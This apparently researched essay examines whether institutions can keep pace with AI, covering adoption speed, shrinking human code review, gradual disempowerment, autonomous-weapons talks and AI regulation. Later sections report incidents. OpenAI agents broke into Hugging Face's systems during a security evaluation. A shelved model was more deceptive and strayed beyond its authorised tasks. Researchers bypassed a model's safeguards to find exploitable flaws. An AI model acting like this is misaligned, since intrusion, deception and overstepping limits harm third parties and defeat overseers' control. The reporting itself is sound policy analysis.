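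Elon Musk's company xAI built a large AI data centre in Memphis faster than officials could decide whether to permit its pollution. The centre was working 122 days after xAI began the project in 2024. The local grid could not supply enough power in time, so the company brought in gas turbines and ran them for about a year before the county granted an air-pollution permit for 15 of them in July 2025. xAI relied on an exemption for temporary equipment, which environmental lawyers said did not apply.

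### What faster factories would do to oversight

Officials usually inspect, license and budget by the year. If the number of factories doubled every year, inspectors would not have seen half of them by the next annual inspection. If it doubled every three months, the share would be 94 per cent. Drones make the problem worse, because inspectors can count missile silos from space but cannot easily find a workshop that makes drones.

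Binder points out that a country that began two years before its rival would be making four times as much of everything, including weapons. The rival might see this coming and attack while it still could. Arms treaties would also become harder to keep, since a government that left one could build a large arsenal before the others had agreed on a response.

If pollution rules limit only what each factory emits, total emissions could double each time the number of factories doubles. Mining would also create a huge amount of waste, because miners process roughly 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. Even Binder's lightweight solar design would need 88 million tonnes of copper to supply 100 terawatts, which implies processing nearly 18 billion tonnes of rock. A cap on total emissions or total mining would work better than a limit per factory, because the total would stay limited however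 fast the factories multiplied, but someone would have to be able to enforce the cap against the owners of the machines.

Those owners could become very powerful. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson starts from the fact that countries growing at the same steady rate keep the same shares of the world economy. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the leader pulls away. He illustrates this with the equation

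Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the pace. Suppose one bloc of countries starts with 60 per cent of world output, the rest have 40 per cent, and the two do not trade or copy each other. When the larger bloc has grown 16-fold, the smaller one has grown less than threefold, and the larger bloc has 90 per cent of the total. It would have gained this dominance without firing a shot.

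In practice, countries do trade and copy. Davidson thinks this is the best objection to his argument, because most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so an American lead in AI would spread as American companies sold their services abroad. He concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest only if it made a determined effort to keep its technology to itself. He thinks the most likely version is a group of allies extending today's limits on chip exports.

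The country with the best AI may not be the one with the most factories. Chinese companies installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 per cent of the world total. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes robotics as central to China's plan for 2026 to 2030. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one.

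Binder also worries about power inside countries. Governments have had to pay some attention to their citizens because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers who live on oil money can often ignore their people, and he fears that full automation could put every government in that position. Elections and courts might still restrain a government that no longer needed its people's work, but without the threat of strikes or unpaid taxes to back them up.

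Binder expects a slow start, which would give people some time to settle who will own the machines and who will oversee them. During the first few years, the owners would still need human builders and electricians, permits for land and power, and parts from other countries. Anyone who supplies these could set conditions then, but would have much less bargaining power once the factories could supply themselves.

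## The objection that adoption is slow enough to manage

The slow start that Binder expects could last far longer than a few years. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however quickly the models improve.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but gradually. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, the interviewer Yascha Mounk objected that something on the scale of electricity still seems fairly abnormal. The label matters less than the claim about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI helps or harms people only once somebody puts it to use, so the harm can't spread faster than the use. In the equation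 for delayed control, gradual adoption amounts to a low growth rate, which even a slow institution can handle.

### Why adoption takes so long

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from the laboratory to the economy into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as programming assistants. People try the products and learn what they are good for. Finally, organisations rearrange their work, training and rules around the products, the stage that takes longest.

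The main precedent for this objection is the electric factory. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains took about 40 years, because owners first had to learn to send power wherever they wanted it, lay out the whole building as a production line, and hire and train people differently.

Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. "Against Predictive Optimization" listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior or outcomes to make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most still used decades-old statistical methods. The health software company Epic built a more complex program to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already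 prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it relied partly on doctors having already suspected the condition.

They also expect firms to keep people in charge out of self-interest, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the market in self-driving cars. Cruise, a more aggressive rival, lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

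The essay explicitly leaves out military AI. That is a large gap, since US forces were using Maven to choose targets on a large scale within a year of the essay's publication.

### An exception for self-improving AI

In September 2025 the two restated their thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, and said they expected 2027 to look much like 2025. They explained that they had said little about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, because they thought the main obstacles to using powerful AI lay outside the technology. A better design would therefore not remove those obstacles, in their view.

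Narayanan has since made the claim more conditional. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement makes future effects unlike past ones. He still thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In an undated online note, he adds that people stay in control partly because AI's work still has to pass through them, and that fully self-improving AI could end this. He thinks regulating self-improvement would be better than limiting computing power.

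The exception may soon matter. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #193* (2026) that Anthropic warned investors it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Faster research would directly speed up only the first stage. People disagree about whether it would also produce AI good enough to do the work that slows the later stages.

### The ordinary economy in 2026

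Most of the 2026 figures are consistent with slow adoption. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey results reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported some effect from AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown.

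Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This growth rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years. A harm that grew at 2.1 per cent a year would take about 33 years to double, so institutions could safely take decades to respond.

Surveys of this kind are better at showing how many people use AI than how much they do with it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. A few heavy users could also change a great deal without moving the average. The productivity figure is an even weaker guide, because it changes for many reasons, and electricity had little visible effect on it for nearly 40 years.

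### What programmers did with AI

Programmers adopted AI early, so faster change should appear in their work first. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their monthly output of pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed to estimate how output would have changed anyway.

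The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average active developer wrote 44 pull requests, up from 21 in early 2025. Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they first used AI and kept rising with practice. Some of the doubling may have come from other changes at the company, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI itself raised output by 46 per cent. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces.

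Conditions for adopting AI were unusually good at the company. It put no limit on the use of AI tools, and spending on the main one rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. Output still took most of a year to double, which is evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow.

Human review did not keep pace as the number of pull requests tripled and the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which they wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19 to 84 per cent. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But that measure misses slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain.

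The company may not be unusual in this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 54,000 to 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter and found that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen by about half since early 2024.

Narayanan and Kapoor had expected something like it. They wrote that if a person must approve every action an AI takes, either the approval becomes a rubber stamp or the firm loses to a less careful rival. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs, which need less human attention.

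In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code becomes finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

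| What they counted | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. Developers put more new apps into the main app stores, but public use of new apps did not increase. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be different.

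Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human work at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Economists describe such a bottleneck with a formula like

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is finished output, A is the work that AI speeds up and H is the human work that has to follow it. The power of −3 matches the study's estimate of how poorly one replaces the other, and the equal weights are only for illustration. If A and H are both 1, Y is 1. Doubling A raises Y by 21 per cent, and even an infinite A would raise it by only 26 per cent.

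That limit holds only as long as people do the later work. The company that He and colleagues studied got past its bottleneck largely by having AI do the reviews. Any firm in a hurry has a reason to remove the human steps that slow adoption, but those steps are often how people keep control.

### Fast industries and small groups

Some industries are adopting AI faster than the national average. Census Bureau figures put AI use above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. At the company in He's study, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90 per cent in roughly a year. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect competition to spread this pattern, because firms that insist on strict human oversight will lose business to firms that let AI decide.

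Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such races are old and that regulators know how to end them. American steamboat and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, until rules made them bear more of the cost. Such rules work best when people can trace a harm to a product, as they can after a car crash. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they have worked badly for social media, where researchers still dispute how the products have affected users.

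A technology can also cause widespread harm when few people have adopted it. Other people's AI-written reports overwhelmed the curl maintainer's team, regardless of whether he used AI himself. Narayanan and Kapoor would place defences where attacks reach their targets, as email filters do against fraud, and they note that AI helps defenders too. But every potential victim has to install such a defence, while a few attackers can start using a new tool at once, so slow adoption makes people less safe in such cases.

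### How people could lose influence gradually

Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that slow adoption would not prevent. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and firms and states need people to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society where it didn't hold.

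| What firms and states need from people | How the need protects people | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Workers can strike or leave | AI labour |
| Spending | Firms make what customers want | Demand from AI-run businesses |
| Taxes | Governments gain from educated, prosperous citizens | Taxes on AI profits |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse orders | Automated surveillance and weapons |
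| Consent | Governments avoid provoking unrest | Systems that predict and prevent protest |

Each firm or ministry replaces people because the replacement is cheaper or better, and each replacement slightly weakens the reason to treat people well. This can happen without any AI system seeking power. Binder's fear that automated states would behave like oil-rich ones is part of this theory.

One reply is that a healthy institution can correct a failing one. If automation takes away people's wages, for instance, the state could tax the machines' owners and give everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues answer that citizens would then depend on the state, which would no longer depend on them for its revenue. Power in one area also helps win power in another. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to influence both laws and public attitudes.

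In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but no longer decide much. In the worse one, they cannot afford land, energy or even food, because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become permanent, which would make it a civilisational risk.

Slow adoption helps only if people still have enough power to correct the problem. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people are losing that power, and a change spread over 30 years might weaken them without ever causing an emergency that prompts them to act.

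### Objections to the theory

People the economy does not need often do well. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Laws and voting rights can evidently outlast the economic conditions that helped produce them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers and soldiers who would object if the state abandoned them, and that Norway still needs Norwegians to run it. These cases weaken the premise but cannot refute it, because no state has ever been able to do without its people.

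Another doubtful assumption is that nobody will interrupt the process. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment combine uninterrupted AI progress with a gradual loss of human power. But if the loss is gradual, people will keep their votes, their savings and jobs that the economy still needs for many years, and they can use these to slow AI down. Narayanan already sees a political backlash, but Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to hesitate to act for fear of falling behind other countries.

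Narayanan and Kapoor worry about many of the same harms, including inequality, concentrated power and the decline of democracy, which they call extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They blame people and companies who use AI for their own ends. If they are right, some people would still hold the power, and the rest of society could try to take it back. Kulveit and colleagues think much of that power might pass to AI systems that no person controls.

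The theory is also hard to test, because the milder outcome it describes would look like prosperity. Kulveit and colleagues give no timetable, but they propose things to measure.

### What each side expects to see

If AI is a normal technology, the share of firms using it should keep rising gradually, and finished products should continue to lag well behind the code that programmers write. More jobs should consist of telling AI what to do and checking the result. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions could clearly be proved wrong. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes both, but grants that they are probably more right than wrong to doubt that the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

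Others expect much faster change. In a speech printed in *Import AI 477* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Clark told economists at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting to prepare for significant, rapid change. Mowshowitz, in *AI #195* (2026), thinks AI that can do all remote work may or may not arrive within a year. If change comes this fast, productivity growth should soon move outside its usual range, and software releases should start to catch up with the amount of code written.

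Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of income that goes to workers, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. According to International Business Times, pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, which puts the year on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. The theory predicts a decline, but the share had been gradually falling for decades before language models existed.

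Kulveit and colleagues and Narayanan and Kapoor can all accept that adoption is slow, so its pace doesn't settle their argument. They disagree about what firms will do when human control costs money, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, firms that stopped checking properly should start again, or find audits that work, once they begin losing customers over bad code. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, human review should keep shrinking as long as profits don't fall.

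## How long rules take: autonomous weapons and frontier AI

If firms keep removing human checks as long as their profits don't fall, only outside rules will make them restore those checks. Governments imposed such rules on steamboats and meatpacking, but they have been slow to do so with AI. Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons in 2013 and still have no treaty. The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021 but could not enforce its rules for the most capable models until August 2026.

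### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects a target and attacks it without anyone approving the strike. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews. Remotely piloted drones and Maven do not meet this definition.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Separate protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and campaigners want a new one for autonomous weapons. The UN disarmament office's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* begins in 2013, when members scheduled a meeting in response to a UN investigator's report. The meeting took place in May 2014 and lasted four days.

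Since then the members have rewritten the delegates' instructions several times. In diplomacy, an "instrument" is any agreed text, from a treaty to a set of guidelines.

| Decided in | What the delegates were to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss questions about the technology |
| 2016 | Explore options and agree on possible recommendations |
| 2021 | Consider proposals and work out possible measures |
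| 2023 | Formulate elements of an instrument, without deciding what kind |
| 2026 | Work out the instrument by 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding |

The instructions have become more definite, at a rate of about one step every three years.

Progress has been slow partly because formal meetings take up so few days each year. The members set up an expert group in 2016, which met for five days in 2017, ten in 2018 and seven in 2019. Its formal sessions up to September 2026 total at least 92 days, or less than five months of ordinary working weeks spread over ten years. Meeting full time would not have finished the job in five months, because delegates also consulted informally and needed time to get instructions from their ministries and armies, but it would almost certainly have taken less than ten years. According to UNODA, the members asked the group in 2023 to finish its latest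 task preferably by the end of 2025. It finished on 4 September 2026.

### How one country can stop the others

The weapons convention decides by consensus, so a single objecting country can block a decision that a majority could pass in the UN General Assembly. The Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* notes that this clearly mattered to the governments that chose the convention for these talks. The advantage of consensus is that any rule adopted has at least the consent of the countries that make the weapons.

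The consensus rule also affects what countries agree to. In September 2026 the expert group agreed on a description of autonomous weapons, confirmed that the existing laws of war apply to them, and recognised that armies need control and human judgement to comply with those laws. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting the following week, Brazil's delegate regretted that the final text no longer mentioned that these weapons need to be reliable and predictable, as every earlier draft had. Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute. A late objection is powerful under a consensus rule because by then everyone else has worked on the text for years and will concede a lot to save it.

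At that September meeting, Russia's delegate promised that his country would work constructively. But when the members' five-yearly review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Russia objected to the agenda. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), it then blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations negotiated informally instead, but they never carried out the formal review of the convention they had come for.

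### The case for a treaty and the case against

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). During a week of talks in March 2026, the number of states that the peace organisation WILPF counted in favour of negotiating rose from just over 40 to more than 70. But The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing* had already reported majority support for some kind of curb in 2021, so a majority was evidently not enough.

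The International Committee of the Red Cross, which watches over the laws of war, objects to letting an algorithm decide who dies, however good the algorithm becomes. Its adviser Georgia Hinds also says in KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) that the law requires a commander to answer for an unlawful attack, and nobody can hold a machine to account. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, adds that criminals and armed groups can buy or build some of these weapons, which they cannot do with nuclear weapons. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners argue for acting before armies depend on the weapons.

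The United States, Russia and Israel reply that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. It already forbids attacks that do not distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever the weapon. Russia's delegate told the September meeting that he saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions. He said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians and that each state should choose its own form of human control. India wanted more time and asked the others not to stigmatise a young technology or hold back legitimate research. Stanciuc reports that two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules.

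Existing law works best at judging an attack after it has happened. It gives an engineer little guidance on how predictable a weapon must be before an army may buy it, which is the question that was dropped from the September text. The American position is also hard to reconcile with the American delegate's statement at the September meeting that the group needed more time on several matters, including how the existing rules apply to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. If those questions are still open, existing law may be sufficient in principle, but armies do not yet know what it requires. The United States proposes to settle them through guidelines.

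Singapore's delegate made the best case for patience. He said a premature binding treaty would hardly be effective if the leading makers of these weapons refused to join, even though many people regard a binding treaty as the gold standard.

The countries that oppose a treaty also have an interest in the outcome. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before American diplomats proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines.

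### The bargain of November 2026

The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, had proposed a two-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Britain, Germany and France wanted to start work on an instrument without deciding whether it would be legally binding, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*. The agreement announced at 4.30 on the Saturday morning set a two-year mandate, as Thöni had proposed, but left the instrument's legal force open, as the Europeans wanted. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the members settled on a word translated as "develop" or "elaborate". Supporters of a treaty gave way in the last hours because they feared ending the talks without an agreement.

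Thöni called the result a significant achievement, since the members had never before agreed to draft an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told Anews that the path to a binding treaty was "still open", though the Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The result is progress compared with the American plan or with no mandate, but it is less impressive given that 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument in a General Assembly committee resolution the previous month. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, explained the gap by saying that diplomats "are very slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

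Even if the experts recommend a treaty in 2028 and every member agrees, the new protocol will enter into force only six months after 20 states have accepted it. The protocol on blinding lasers took two years and nine months to enter into force. At that pace, rules on autonomous weapons would begin in 2031, almost 18 years after the members first took up the subject. Under the limit of 1.44 doubling times, an institution that takes 18 years to respond can control a problem purely by reacting only if the problem takes at least twelve and a half years to double.

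A treaty can also come before a weapon is widely used, and one on autonomous weapons still might. Activists quoted by the Los Angeles Times say that armed drones have struck targets on their own in some conflicts, but that armies have not widely introduced drones that do this. In Sudan, where the UN attributes 80 per cent of this year's civilian deaths to drones, people still control the drones remotely.

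### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk, banning a few, imposing strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring and policing, and requiring little of the rest. This scheme did not fit a single model with many different uses. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal, while the EU's governments and Parliament were still discussing the text, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models before finishing it.

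The long procedure helped here because it let legislators correct the proposal before it became law, which is the benefit Rinehart sees in waiting. A law passed within a year would have missed the most important AI product of the decade, and legislators would have had to start again.

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. The bans applied from February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. The Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026, so for a year it could not punish companies that neglected them. It can now evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its maker up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

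The high-risk duties were due to begin on that day in August. The EU postponed most of them to December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. Companies had also lobbied for relief.

### State laws and federal bills in America

American states have moved faster with narrower laws. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish their safety plans, protect employees who report dangers, and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days. A state senator introduced the bill in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. New York's RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster,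 though the audits start only in 2028.

| Rule | Proposed | In effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU bans on the worst uses | April 2021 | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | April 2021, in a draft without them | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| EU power to enforce those duties | April 2021, in a draft without them | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
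| Most EU high-risk duties | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | January 2027 | Under 6 months from signature |
| Autonomous weapons protocol | First discussed 2013 | None agreed | At least 15 years |

California's law took almost two years rather than one if we count from SB 1047, a stronger bill that the same senator introduced in February 2024 and the governor vetoed that September. California got the later law passed by dropping much of what the industry had fought. The states have mostly passed laws that make companies disclose what they are doing. Europe's law, which took much longer, also lets regulators take a model off the market.

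Congress has passed nothing comparable. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three proposals before Congress in early December: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Bills lapse if they have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors must then reintroduce them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so they would begin in July 2028 if it were enacted on the new Congress's first day.

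### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Its approximate date is well known, so it is a good starting point for measuring how long rules take.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Time since the break-in |
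|---|---|---|
| August | METR, an independent evaluator, publishes a brief investigation | About 1 month |
| By mid-October | The European Commission has reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models | About 3 months |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | About 4 months |
| December | The Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies, according to Bloomberg | About 5 months |

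This is fast by the standards of public authorities. After the Flash Crash, American regulators took almost five months just to publish an explanation, and the Pentagon has still not published one for the school in Minab. METR could move faster than these authorities because it needed no legal authority and was not trying to prove a case in court.

But response delay runs until a correction takes effect, and neither a lawsuit nor a planned investigation changes how a company tests its agents. California alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, and a court may take years to decide. The Commission's enforcement powers began only weeks after the break-in, and some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts this kind of testing beyond its reach. If they are right, a law that took five years to produce covers models on sale but not the laboratory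 where the agents got loose. In Bennett Moses's terms, the Act would cover too little, and the EU would have to amend it to regulate such tests.

Meanwhile, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so by the time a court orders any remedy, the company will have moved on to newer models.

### Models halted within days

Governments can act very quickly when they use powers they already have. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had unveiled only days before. Anthropic then switched both off for every customer (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 became available again to everyone, but Mythos 5 only to American organisations that the government had approved (Associated Press, 2026,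 *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*).

The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to search for software flaws that an attacker could exploit. That is a serious concern because such models find many flaws and people are slow to repair them. The order can be compared to a trading pause, since a temporary halt is also easy to reverse. Customers lose some weeks of use, but nobody can recall an attack method once it has spread.

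Anthropic disagreed with the decision but agreed that a government should be able to block a model, a power it had called for two days earlier. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, the company complained that officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of one narrow bypass, which it thought did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company had money at stake, and the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, replied that some things matter more than "revenue cycles", but she did not address the complaint about evidence.

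The order's weakest part is its form. It applied only to foreign nationals, although a bypass works equally well for an American criminal. Everyone lost access only because Anthropic shut the models down completely. The Commerce Department probably used export control because that was the tool it already had. Unlike a trading pause, the order was also not based on a published limit, so developers could not have known in advance which bypass would get a model withdrawn.

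The government's history with the company makes the decision harder to trust. In February, during the dispute over Anthropic's contract terms, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis by Harris and Cho written for Congress, reports that one court permanently struck down a designation, finding that it violated the Constitution and proper procedure, but that an appeals court let another stand. The bypass was real, and this history does not prove that the June order was a reprisal. But too little evidence was published for outsiders to rule that out.

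It was therefore defensible to halt the models for a few days while experts checked Amazon's finding. Keeping the reasons vague was unjustified, because an agency can stop a product quickly and still publish its reasons a few days later.

Washington is also setting up a more orderly process for vetting models. Trump signed an executive order that lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Developers take part voluntarily, and officials were still working out the details when the restrictions ended. In late June, OpenAI temporarily limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request.

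Companies can stop their own models even sooner. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but by 28 September it had shelved the model, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). It did so because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, said its safety chief, Saachi Jain. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

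This decision looks better judged than the June order. OpenAI had test results directly relevant to the danger, and it acted before anyone depended on the model, so the halt delayed it by a few weeks. Its agents had broken into another company two months earlier, so it also had good reason to take signs of disobedience seriously. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and graded the results itself. The public can see that one model failed, but cannot know whether the next one passed comfortably or whether a company under more commercial pressure would have stopped.

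### Procedure, missing evidence and opposing interests

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes faster than evidence about its risks arrives. A government that acts early may lock in a rule that does not work, and one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected. Developers also know far more about their models than officials do.

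Missing evidence explains much of the delay in making rules for frontier AI. In 2021 nobody could have drafted sensible duties for models that did not yet exist. But the basic facts of the July break-in were public within about a month. Lawyers need firmer proof than METR's short report could provide, but procedure has taken up most of the time since August.

Missing evidence is now a weak excuse for delaying rules on autonomous weapons. The American delegate said in September that the group had long struggled to agree on a description of the weapons, and it now has one. Technical questions remain, but a drafting group with a deadline could work on them. The consensus rule and the limit of ten days of meetings a year explain the delay better. Still, the same convention agreed under the same rule to ban blinding lasers in 1995, before armies used them widely, because consensus is slow mainly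 when a powerful member wants the weapon.

In June the United States government stopped two AI models within days of their release, based on evidence it would not put in writing. In November it asked for five more years to discuss guidelines for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of talks. The cases differ because a government can give orders to a company but needs other countries to agree to a treaty. Still, the United States itself asked for the longer timetable, and a treaty would restrain its own armed forces, which the June order did not.

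States that want a treaty could test how much of the delay is procedural by negotiating outside the convention. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that these states should be prepared to do so, and Stop Killer Robots has suggested using the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Campaigners took this route with landmines. In October 1996, Canada invited governments to write a ban, and they signed it 14 months later. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, have withdrawn from the ban since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

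## Proposals to slow the technology, speed up institutions or prepare early

If campaigners took the weapons talks outside the UN convention, they might finish a treaty in a year or two, as they did with landmines, but AI companies replace their best models every few months. Proposals to close this gap would slow AI down, prepare for it early, limit the damage it can do, or make governments faster. These are also the four remedies for a late response in control theory, but in politics each has opponents.

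### A ban, a pause and a slower pace

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules and can review models, according to a summary titled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison. The United States would seek agreements and use export controls to stop anyone else from building superintelligence.

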